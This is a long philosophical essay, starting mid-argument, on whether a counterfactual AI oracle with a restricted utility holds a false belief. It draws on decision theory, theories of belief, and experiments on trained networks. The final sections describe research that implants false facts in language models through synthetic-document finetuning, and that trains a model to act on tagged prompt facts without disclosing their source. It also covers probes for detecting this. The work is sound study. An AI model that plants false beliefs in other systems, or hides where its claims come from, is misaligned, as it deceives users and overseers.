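On Wei Dai's view, Heretic has different values and is making no mistake. Greaves cannot say this, because the Born rule is part of what makes quantum mechanics testable. Without it, Everett's theory predicts little more than that every possible result will happen to somebody, and almost no experiment could count against it.

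### How branch weights answer to evidence

Greaves and Myrvold (2008) address this problem in *Everett and evidence*. In *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem* (2007), a talk on their joint work, Greaves aimed to give a single account of evidence for both theories with chances and theories with branches. The account builds on the decision theory of Savage and de Finetti, which assumes no particular physics. Dawid and Thébault (2014) say that in this approach the weights are a basic feature of the branches, assigned by the Born rule, and are not themselves probabilities.

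The calculation uses branch weights the way ordinary statistics uses chances. Suppose a physicist considers two branching theories equally likely. In each measurement, "up" has a weight of 0.8 under the first theory and 0.5 under the second. Eight of ten measurements then come out up. This sequence has a weight of 0.8^8 × 0.2^2 under the first theory and 0.5^10 under the second. The ratio is about 6.9, so the physicist should favour the first theory by nearly 7 to 1.

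On this account, the physicist still has ordinary credences about which theory is true. Evidence changes those credences, and the physicist's concern for future branches changes with them. The weights guide what a person cares about, but the person cannot choose them according to taste.

Critics can still object that the evidence misleads some successors. If the first theory is true, some of them see six or fewer ups in ten measurements and become more confident in the second theory. Together they have about 12% of the weight, but that is reassuring only to someone who already thinks that weight determines how much a successor matters. Greaves observes that theories of chance have a similar problem. An unlikely run of results never strictly refutes such a theory, and people treat it as confirmed when it gave a high probability to the kind of result they saw.

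### Whether caring can be inaccurate

The main objection to this view is that credences are judged against the facts, while degrees of caring are not. Joyce first argues that people can have beliefs that make no difference to their preferences. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think that some events are unlikely and that some things are evidence for others. If beliefs were only an aspect of preference, this person could have none. Someone with mild, bounded desires would also be unable to judge whether a very good event was more likely than a very bad one whenever the Jeffrey–Bolker freedom left the comparison open. Joyce finds it absurd that people should need stronger desires to have more opinions.

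Joyce therefore treats an agent's preferences as separate from its *confidence ranking*, which orders propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are. If the confidence ranking obeys suitable axioms, exactly one probability function fits it. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) uses confidence and preference together to obtain a unique probability. This doesn't show how an observer could discover an agent's confidence, but Joyce denies that choices are the only evidence that matters.

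Once an agent's beliefs are separated from how much it cares about each outcome, the beliefs can be scored for accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* surveys work that applies decision theory to credences, often by measuring how close they are to the truth. One common score is the squared difference between a credence and 1 if the event happens, or 0 if it doesn't. Over many tosses of a fair coin, a credence of 1/2 in heads has an average error of 0.25, while a credence of 2/3 has an average error of (1/9 + 4/9)/2, or about 0.28. An agent that has a credence of 1/2 and cares twice as much about heads bets like an agent with a credence of 2/3, but its beliefs are more accurate. No fact about the coin could make its extra concern for heads inaccurate.

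The other half of the reply, that observation corrects credences, is less decisive. Evidence leaves a fixed multiplier on whole worlds unchanged, whether it is part of the agent's prior or its utility. The agent with a credence of 2/3 also won't detect its own inaccuracy. Calculated with that credence, its expected error is 2/3 × 1/9 + 1/3 × 4/9, or about 0.22, while a credence of 1/2 would have an error of 0.25. Only somebody who compares the agent's credence with how coins actually land would find it inaccurate.

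A defender of Wei Dai's reading can therefore deny that there is a single actual world to compare the agent's beliefs with. If all possible worlds are real, the coin lands heads in some and tails in others, and an agent that concentrates on the heads worlds has no false belief about what exists. Wei Dai's commenter was unconvinced, having tried wishful thinking when younger, and held that a person who tries it experiences failure. Even if wishes come true in some worlds, the commenter had evidence of not living in one of them.

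Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, is sympathetic to defining probability through bets but feels the same difficulty. If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room, it seems wrong to shrug this off as a preference, like a favourite flavour of ice cream. A bet for dollars on hyperinflation would also mislead an observer, as the husband's bets on the operation did, because dollars would be worth very little if hyperinflation happened. To avoid this, Matolcsi suggests imagining a prize that the event cannot affect, such as a new happy planet far away.

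Matolcsi uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to show that even a careful choice of prize may not be enough. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time, she chooses between a chocolate she gets only if the coin landed heads and a chocolate she gets with a fixed probability p. If she values two forgotten chocolates twice as much as one, she is indifferent when 1/2 = p/2 + p, so p is 1/3. If a second, identical chocolate adds nothing when she has forgotten the first, only the chance of eating at least one matters. She is then indifferent when 1/2 = p/2 + [1 − (1 − p)^2]/2, so p is about 0.38. Her "probability" of heads therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

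Matolcsi gives up on probabilities for questions like this and asks which decision somebody has to make. He still finds them useful for questions about rain or hyperinflation, given some assumptions about what kind of world we live in. Whether an oracle's message is erased seems to be the same kind of question as whether it will rain. Engineers can check the channel's records, which will nearly always show that an oracle is wrong if it is certain of erasure every time, but which could never show that an oracle cares about the wrong worlds.

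## What makes an agent's state a belief

The channel's records can prove an oracle wrong only if the oracle has a belief about the channel, and its choices do not settle whether it has one. That depends on what a belief is, which philosophers have answered in several ways. Suppose two oracles send messages through a channel where noise erases one message in 100, and neither can influence the noise. The *believer* has an ordinary utility and is certain that the noise will erase its next message. The *indifferent oracle* gives that erasure a credence of 0.01, but has a restricted utility, under which its answers matter only if the erasure happens. Both oracles give the same answer to every question.

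### Readiness to act

On a *dispositional* view, believing something means being ready to act as if it were true. If this readiness includes only what an agent would do with its present desires, both oracles believe that their message will vanish.

An example from Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, shows that this version of the view ascribes too many beliefs. Sully, a Boston Red Sox fan, can have one of two bets for free. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win baseball's World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins again this year. Sully remembers that the Red Sox won in 2004.

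| | Red Sox win this year | Red Sox don't win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $50 | $0 |
| Bet B | $60 | $0 |

Sully takes B, as would a fan who was certain the team would win this year, but nobody would conclude from this that Sully is certain. His choice makes no difference in the right-hand column, so for this one choice he is like the indifferent oracle. However, Sully will reveal his doubts in other choices, for instance by refusing to bet his house on the team winning, while the oracle's indifference covers every choice it makes.

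Weatherson uses the example to make a different point. Sully takes the 2004 victory for granted, so it holds in both columns of his table. His friend Mack isn't quite sure of the year. Mack thinks 2004 very likely, works out that B is probably better, and also takes B. According to Weatherson, believing something is a matter of being willing to use it as an input to deliberation. When different inputs lead to the same choice, the inputs determine what the person believes. The believer's table needs only one column, in which the noise erases the message. The indifferent oracle's table has a second column, where every answer scores the same. So only the believer takes the erasure for granted. (An agent with a credence of 0.99 in the erasure would keep both columns, like Mack. Weatherson is describing outright belief, which is stronger than a high credence.)

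In 1984 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief as a kind of disposition. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, "whatever they are", if it and one's other beliefs were true. If "whatever they are" refers to the desires the agent happens to have, the indifferent oracle counts as believing X, because its answers serve its desires well in the worlds of X. If it refers to any desires the agent might have, we need to know what the oracle would do if it wanted something else.

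### The best overall interpretation

In the 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out his beliefs and desires. On this *interpretivist* approach, Karl's beliefs are those that the best overall account of him ascribes to him. In a good account, Karl's beliefs and desires give him sensible reasons for what he does. A good account is also charitable, ascribing roughly the beliefs and desires that a reasonable person with his history would have. His beliefs should also show in what he is disposed to say.

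Two accounts explain the indifferent oracle's answers equally well:

| Account | Belief about the erasure | Desire |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Unreasonable, given the delivery records | Ordinary |
| Restricted utility | Reasonable | Strange |

Under the principle of charity, ascribing a false belief to the oracle and ascribing a restricted utility to it each have one fault. Lewis later argued that an interpreter should prefer to ascribe simple desires. For example, we should think that people want a long life, and not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. A restricted utility is contrived in the same way, since the oracle wants accuracy if the noise erases its message and otherwise wants nothing. The oracle will also say yes if asked whether the noise will erase the message. An interpreter who knew only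 its behaviour and evidence might therefore ascribe the false belief to it, and would have to interpret an oracle that did hold that belief in the same way.

But Lewis's interpreter also knows how the oracle works inside. If the oracle's program stores the number 0.01 and contains a line that makes the reward constant outside X, the second account fits much better. So interpretivism supports Armstrong only if the interpreter is allowed to look at the mechanism.

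### What representation theorems leave open

Savage's theorem assigns exactly one probability function to any agent that obeys the axioms. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda, 2000) argues that the theorem still does not single out the agent's real degrees of belief, even if we set aside state-dependent utility. If so, the theorem does not make this kind of judgement unnecessary. Zynda's alternative multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1, which gives a scale from 1 to 10. The walker's credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in dry weather become 2.8 and 8.2. These add up to 11, so they break the laws of probability.

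The walker's choices still fit these numbers if we replace expected utility with another rule, which subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying it by the utility:

| | Score on Zynda's scale | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 1.8 × 6 + 7.2 × 8 = 68.4 | 7.6 |
| Leave it at home | 1.8 × 0 + 7.2 × 10 = 72 | 8 |

Each score is nine times the expected utility, so the ranking is the same. Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them. Anyone who thinks the theorem reveals real degrees of belief needs a further reason to prefer the usual representation, such as its simplicity.

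Zynda's scale arguably only relabels the same opinions, as Fahrenheit relabels Celsius. *Realism and representations in decision theory* proposes an account of when two representations are different psychological models and when they are two ways of saying the same thing. Unlike Zynda's scale, Armstrong's exchange of probability for utility does not keep events in the same order of likelihood. An agent with a credence of 1/2 in heads whose utilities are doubled if the coin lands heads considers heads and tails equally likely, while the matching agent with a false belief considers heads twice as likely as tails. If agents really have even a rough ranking of events by likelihood, these two are in different psychological states.

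Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object more generally that a representation need not describe what is really there. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, but his preferences haven't changed, so he still prefers the acts that keep her safe. The theorem therefore still assigns him his old credences and utilities.

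The theorem misdescribes Holmes, whose actions do not match his state of mind. It also misdescribes the indifferent oracle, whose actions do match its state of mind, by assigning the erasure a probability of 1. Meacham and Weisberg mention agents with state-dependent utilities among the cases that the standard theorems get wrong.

Defining an agent's degree of belief as the number that the theorem assigns would make V_V right about the oracle by definition. Meacham and Weisberg call such a number a "degree of belief*" and doubt that it can replace the ordinary notion. Beliefs are connected with emotion, perception and memory as well as with choice. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless and would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. The definition would also make decision theory's advice empty, because any agent with degrees of belief* automatically maximises expected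 utility. Experiments also suggest that most people's preferences break the axioms, and under this definition those people would have no degrees of belief* at all.

They favour a "modest" alternative, in which credence and utility are theoretical notions that start from the everyday ideas of confidence and desire. Psychologists then have to find out how these notions behave and whether they are viable. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek also reject defining degrees of belief through bets or preferences, and they propose leaving the concept undefined. They think it is justified because the best theory of rational belief and decision is based on it. On either proposal, an oracle's effective probability is only evidence about its credence, and that evidence is misleading if the oracle's utility is restricted.

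### An inner state with a role

*Representational* theories identify beliefs with something inside the agent. In Jerry Fodor's version, a belief is a sentence-like representation that the mind stores and uses to guide reasoning and action. This view has difficulty explaining degrees of belief, since a mind either stores a sentence or does not. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) argues that they depend partly on our dispositions to form representations. An oracle might then have a credence of 0.01 without storing that number, as long as it would form suitable representations when the question came up. A *functional* view is broader and identifies a belief by its typical causes and effects, whatever it consists of.

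The indifferent oracle's credence is formed as beliefs usually are, since it comes from the delivery records and would change if they did. But it may not affect the oracle's choices as beliefs usually do. The 0.01 multiplies the value of every answer equally, so engineers could delete it without changing any answer. If they had trained the oracle only to choose well by its restricted utility, the training would not have rewarded it for estimating that number accurately, or at all. Armstrong's statement that the oracle is "fully aware" that people will read its message therefore describes one way of building the oracle, and does not follow from the utility function.

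But the oracle may have to learn the number indirectly. If a user asks how many of the next 1,000 messages on the channel will get through, it has to know the channel's general error rate, because even in the worlds where noise erases its own answer, about 990 of the others will arrive. It could then use that rate to estimate the chance that its own message will get through.

An *epistemic* view adds that a belief is supposed to be accurate and to change with the evidence. The indifferent oracle's credence passes this test. The believer's certainty fails it, because it is inaccurate and no delivery record can lower it. Philosophers disagree about whether clinical delusions are beliefs for a similar reason, since evidence so rarely changes them. On a strict epistemic view, the indifferent oracle has no false belief, and perhaps the believer doesn't either. The believer's certainty is then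 a fixed weight on some worlds, which Armstrong's method puts into the utility instead. A believer with a credence of 0.99 would be easier to classify, since a report about its own message could change that credence.

### Giving both agents a new goal

Suppose the engineers give both oracles another job, which is to decide whether to send a backup copy of each message by courier. Sending a backup subtracts 1 unit of utility, and having one adds 20 units if the noise erases the original. This new utility replaces the old one and counts in every world.

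| | Credence in the erasure | Value of sending a backup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 1 | 1 × 20 − 1 = 19 | Send |
| Indifferent oracle | 0.01 | 0.01 × 20 − 1 = −0.8 | Don't send |

The two agents had agreed about everything, but they now behave very differently. Over 1,000 messages, the believer spends 1,000 units on backups and can expect to save about 200. The indifferent oracle immediately acts on the true probability, because its credence was never wrong.

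V_V's side can reply that the engineers have changed the agents being compared. The claim was that an agent with a restricted utility acts exactly like one with a false belief. It does not cover the agents that result once the restricted utility is gone.

The reply is correct about what the equivalence covers, but beliefs normally persist when goals change. Someone who thinks a shop is closed won't go there for milk or bread, but may go there to burgle it. We ascribe the belief largely because it helps us predict what the person will do as their aims change. An effective probability that disappears when the goal changes can't help us do that.

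A deeper difficulty is that changing an agent's goal without changing its beliefs requires us to tell the two apart. An observer who had described the indifferent oracle as believing X and having ordinary preferences would say that the engineers changed its belief as well as its goal. According to this observer, they should have kept the belief fixed by giving the oracle a courier utility that counted only in the worlds of X, and it would then have sent every backup. The engineers can determine whether the belief changed only by looking at how the oracle works, and three designs give different answers.

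In the first design, described in the table above, the program stores its credences separately from its utility, and the engineers overwrite only the utility.

In the second, a filter between the goal and the planner restricts every goal to the worlds of X. This oracle sends all the backups, and it will act like the believer whatever goal it is given. This filter looks much more like a belief than a restriction on a single goal does. Weatherson describes a man called Stubbie, who uses the same street directory for hiking as for driving and the same simple economic model for every forecast, although he knows there are excellent reasons not to. Weatherson concludes that Stubbie really believes the model. By that standard, an oracle that plans every task as if the noise will erase its message may believe that it will, whatever number it has stored elsewhere.

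The third design stores only the product of probability and utility for each world. To give it a new goal, the engineers must supply new products, and whether it then sends the backups depends on the probabilities they use to calculate them. There seems to be no fact about what this oracle believes about the erasure.

### Recovering a model from many goals

The reply that a new goal makes a new agent is much weaker for a machine that takes its goal as an input, as many AI systems do. Such a machine already has dispositions to act on each of many goals it could be given. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if the machine is good enough at achieving a wide enough range of goals, an observer can use its choices alone to work out the probabilities that govern its surroundings.

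*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that "world model" has no settled meaning and can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

Their method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a wire loses one message in five on average, and the agent will send ten messages. The agent's first action must commit it to one of two outcomes, either that the wire loses at most k of the ten or that it loses more than k.

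| k | Chance of losing at most k | Chance of losing more than k | Better commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | At most k |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | At most k |

A perfect agent switches between k = 1 and k = 2, so an observer can infer that the wire loses roughly two messages in ten. Longer runs give a more precise estimate.

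The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and does not randomise. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The observer can then recover any transition probability P with an error of at most:

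√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the wire, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. For an erasure with a probability of one in a billion, the bound on the error is about 0.000005, nearly 5,000 times that probability. So at this level of competence, the theorem does not guarantee that an observer could tell whether an oracle thinks the chance of erasure is one in a billion or one in a million.

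Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 1/2. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

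The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent pursues it. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which uses a goal and a model to find a policy, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a policy and a model to find a goal. Their result uses a policy and a goal to find a model. An observer of a filtered oracle would be wrong about its goal. If the oracle counts success only in worlds where the wire loses all ten messages, it will commit to "more than k" for every k up to 9. An observer who assumed the oracle was pursuing its stated goal would infer that it was certain the wire would lose every message.

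The theorem also does not recover false beliefs, because it applies only to competent agents. An agent that is certain the wire loses everything makes the same commitments as the filtered oracle. It is not competent, since at k = 5 its choice succeeds less than 1% of the time, when the other choice would succeed more than 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model, and the procedure then recovers that model. This variant would distinguish the believer from an indifferent oracle of the first design, as long as the new goals replaced the old restriction.

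They point out that Savage's theorem can be used to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, which needn't have learned anything about the world. Their own theorem shows that a competent agent has learned something, but they claim only that its policy encodes a model. The agent might not use that model to plan, and they draw no conclusion about what it knows. A defender of the representational view would require more than an encoded model before calling the agent's state a belief.

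*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem, in which the environment varies and the goal stays fixed. The agent makes a single decision, which cannot affect the environment. An observer knows the agent's utility function and sees what it does after each of many changes to the environment. If the agent always chooses optimally, the observer can reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that bears on the agent's utility, except in rare, finely balanced cases. If the agent chooses slightly less than optimally, the reconstruction is approximate.

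For example, suppose a machine forces rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and the walker with the umbrella knows q. The chance of rain is then q + (1 − q) × 0.2. An ordinary walker starts taking the umbrella when this chance reaches 1/4, which happens when q is 1/16. An observer who knows the walker's utilities and sees the switch at 1/16 can work backwards to 0.2, the walker's probability of rain when the machine leaves the weather alone.

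A walker who cares only about rainy days takes the umbrella at every value of q. The observer therefore never sees the walker switch and can't use this method to infer the walker's credence in rain, even though the observer knows that the walker is indifferent to dry days. Richens and Everitt exclude such agents by assuming that the best decision depends on how likely events are.

### Asking the agent

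Another test is to ask each oracle how likely the erasure is. An answer is an act, so it depends on the reward. Suppose the engineers use a proper scoring rule. The oracle reports a number r between 0 and 1, and the penalty is (1 − r)² if the erasure happens and r² if it doesn't. If its credence is p, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when r equals p. So an honest report is best, as a proper scoring rule requires.

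If the penalty applies only in the worlds of X, the second term on the left disappears, leaving p(1 − r)². This is smallest when r is 1, for any p above zero.

| | Penalty only in worlds of X | Penalty in all worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Believer reports | 1 | 1 |
| Indifferent oracle reports | 1 | 0.01 |

The indifferent oracle's "yes" is weak evidence of a false belief, because the oracle is not penalized for a wrong yes. More generally, if an agent has credence p in X and the designers multiply the penalty in X by m, its best report is mp / (mp + 1 − p). For example, if the penalty is doubled on heads, an agent with a credence of 1/2 in heads reports 2/3, which equals its effective probability.

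Rewarding accuracy in all worlds is a new goal, so V_V's side could again reply that the agent has changed. But the engineers can make a smaller change by keeping the restricted utility for the oracle's ordinary answers and adding a separate reward for the accuracy of one extra number. If the number has no effect on the score for the ordinary answer, the oracle chooses each independently. It still answers every question as the believer does, and reports 0.01 beside the answer. The extra reward also gives it no reason to manipulate its readers, since they cannot change whether the noise erased the message.

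The two parts must be separate. If the old restricted penalty applied to the same number as the new one, with equal weight, the penalty would count double in the worlds of X and the oracle would report about 0.02. If the old penalty had 10,000 times the weight of the new one, the oracle would report about 0.99.

The scoring rule also relies on the oracle valuing a point equally in every world, so the test has the same limits as any other attempt to infer beliefs from choices. Further evidence would have to come from inside the system, which researchers can examine in trained networks.

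### When the dispute is about a word

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "belief", Armstrong and V_V would agree about how the oracle chooses its answers. They could still disagree about how it would act if given a new goal, what it would report if it were rewarded for accuracy in every possible world, and whether it stores a credence that follows the delivery records.

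| What makes something a belief | Does the indifferent oracle believe in the erasure? | The dispute is |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to act on present desires | Yes | Verbal |
| The best account of behaviour and evidence | Only if the believer does | Verbal |
| Readiness to act on any desires | No, unless a filter confines every goal | Substantive |
| The best account of all the physical facts | It depends on the mechanism | Substantive |
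| An input to deliberation or an inner state with a certain role | No, if it reasons with a separate credence | Substantive |
| A state that answers to evidence | No | Substantive |

On the first two views, "it is certain of the erasure" and "it cares only about the erasure" describe the same facts, and Armstrong already accepted those facts when he said that the oracle acts as if it believed in the erasure. On the other views, his denial that the oracle actually believes this could be false. The denial is true of the design that keeps credences and utility separate, and doubtful for the design with a filter. If an oracle stores only the products of credence and utility, no fact about it could make either Armstrong or V_V right.

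## Trained networks and language models

Each oracle so far had a designer who chose where to keep its credences and where to keep its utility. Engineers training a neural network instead choose a training signal, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters, possibly billions of them, until its outputs score well. The procedure doesn't reserve any parameters for probabilities or utilities, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether a trained network has beliefs that are distinct from whatever it pursues.

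### A network that learns only from erased answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. It is a working counterfactual oracle because it learns only from erased forecasts. Its input identifies a company, its single hidden layer has 128 units, and its output is one forecast. If nobody sees the forecast, profits range from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last.

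When people read a forecast, the company earns 70% of its unpublicised profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a forecast of 6 for a company that would have earned 6 proves too low. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true:

| | Profit if the network forecasts 6 | Profit if the network forecasts 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer erased | 6 | 6 |
| Answer published | 7.8 | 10.5 |

For every company, the forecast that would come true if published is 1.75 times b, the profit without publicity. The network never learned these forecasts. By the end of training it forecast b almost perfectly for every company, so its forecast is wrong by 0.3b whenever people read it. Across the 26 companies, these errors give a mean squared error of about 19.1.

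Armstrong said that an oracle of this kind is fully aware that people read most of its answers and doesn't care. This network has no such awareness. Its input contains nothing about the channel, its output cannot express a probability of erasure, and its training never rewarded estimating one. It produces one number per company, the profit after an erasure, and no estimate for the case where its answer is published.

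If the engineers had instead erased every answer and rewarded accuracy without restriction, a network starting from the same parameters would have received the same corrections in the same order and finished with the same parameters. Someone examining the network therefore could not tell whether it was trained with a restricted reward or in a world where erasure was certain.

### Weighting the loss or changing the data

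Engineers more often want to give some cases extra weight than to ignore the rest. They can do this by multiplying the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, or by making those cases more common in the training data. The first resembles a change of utility and the second a change of probability. If two groups of cases make up fractions f₁ and f₂ of the data, with weights w₁ and w₂ and losses V₁ and V₂, the average loss is:

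f₁ × w₁ × V₁ + f₂ × w₂ × V₂

Only the products of frequency and weight affect the average loss, just as only the products of probability and utility mattered to Armstrong's agents. But networks usually learn from a few examples at a time, and two methods with the same average loss can then behave differently. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) gives a one-parameter example. Two groups should count for 40% and 60% of the loss, but they make up 90% and 10% of the data. The loss has a low point at −1, which suits the first group, and a lower one at 1, which suits the second.

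Engineers who resample draw examples in the proportions 40 to 60. At the learning rate in the example, each case from the second group then halves the parameter's distance from 1. Engineers who reweight leave the data alone and multiply the second group's loss by 6. Each rare case from that group then moves the parameter six times as far, so the parameter overshoots 1 and lands twice as far away on the other side. If it starts at a distance of 0.1, the distance grows to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. The fifth rare case moves the parameter into the region around −1, where it stays. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) proves the same pattern for heavily imbalanced datasets. The two methods are equivalent if each step uses all the data, but weighting makes individual steps more variable.

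In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found a larger discrepancy. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data this effect had disappeared. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a given test picture, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting points.

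A weight can change a decision only if an agent must choose one act for several worlds, as in the umbrella example, where the walker must choose before knowing whether it will rain. A walker who could see the day's weather in advance would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, even if the utility of wet days were doubled. A network with enough parameters to fit every training picture is in a similar position, because it need not do worse on cats to do better on dogs. But a picture with a weight of exactly zero never affects the network, however long training lasts, so the counterfactual oracle's restriction does not wear off.

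Changing the data did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the pictures of one animal, the trained networks labelled more test pictures as the other animal, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. But removing pictures of cats also gives a network less evidence about what cats look like, so the experiment does not cleanly compare probability with utility. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect of weighting the loss, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network.

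Later work supports the main finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained theoretically why the effect fades, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments with consistent results. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model, the weights change the order in which a network learns but not the final result.

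Many networks aren't trained long enough for the loss weights to stop mattering. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the weights stopped affecting a language network only after more than 100 passes through the data, while engineers normally fine-tune such a network for three or four. If a model is too simple to fit every case, the weights affect it permanently. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) examines logistic regression, which adds up evidence for and against a label and then adds a constant. Weighting the loss changes little except the constant, and has almost the same effect as adding data. Since the total is the logarithm of the odds, changing the constant multiplies the odds by the same factor in every case, which is Armstrong's original operation.

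Putting the utility into training can make a network perform worse. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers can weight pneumonia X-rays by 99 during training, or train without weights and apply the factor of 99 to the network's probabilities afterwards. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that the second method did better at every stage of training, even when they judged both by the weighted loss. They argue that weights reduce the incentive to learn. With a weight of 99, the best output is 0.92 for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for a patient with a 50% chance, so telling the two apart reduces the loss only slightly. The second method keeps probability and utility separate, but only because the engineers impose that separation from outside the network.

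### Implanting a false fact

A *language model* is a neural network that produces text, and it may well have learned something about its own situation. Researchers can also give it a false belief through *synthetic document finetuning*, a method close to forging reports. One model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train a second model to predict the text of those documents.

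Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in the model Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time, with 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. One of the facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For comparison, they also tried a persuasive *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions placed before a conversation, and a technique that edits the model's parameters directly. They tested how deeply the model believed each fact in three ways:

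- *Generality*: whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness*: whether the fact survives a challenge, such as a four-turn debate with another model, or an instruction that says the model has learned something false and should answer with what it actually believes.
- *Internal representation*: whether the network's internal activity when it reads the false claim resembles its activity when it reads true ones.

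Like giving the oracles a courier job, the first two tests change what the model is trying to do and check whether the supposed belief persists. Direct editing did badly throughout. Models given a persuasive prompt used the false fact in code and estimates but often gave it up when challenged, as one would expect of a model following an instruction to treat the fact as true. Models trained on documents mostly defended it. When Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments), it still seldom gave up the false fact.

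The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither "believes it" nor "is pretending" describes this model well.

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe classified most of the implanted facts as true. But it did the same for facts supplied in a prompt, which the models abandoned under pressure, so passing this test is not enough for belief. Slocum and colleagues then built a stricter probe by implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searching for any pattern that distinguished the false ones from the true ones.

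| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the model's knowledge ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
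| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Detection does not prove disbelief either, because the synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been detecting those words.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that implanting a fact in a model does not make it any easier to establish whether the model believes it. Researchers must still use the same methods they would use for any other belief, and the model may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts.

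### A model that acts on whatever its prompt states

Implanting facts one by one is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*). They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in tags before each document, and tested it on facts it had never seen. They use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it believes", as Armstrong did in 2015. Their *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the fact and never mention the tags or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning.

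The original model's answers often agreed with a tagged fact but nearly always mentioned the fact's source. The model's belief rate on simple questions was 0.09, and it rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. But when a user pushed back, the trained model abandoned the fact more readily than a model that had learned the same fact from documents.

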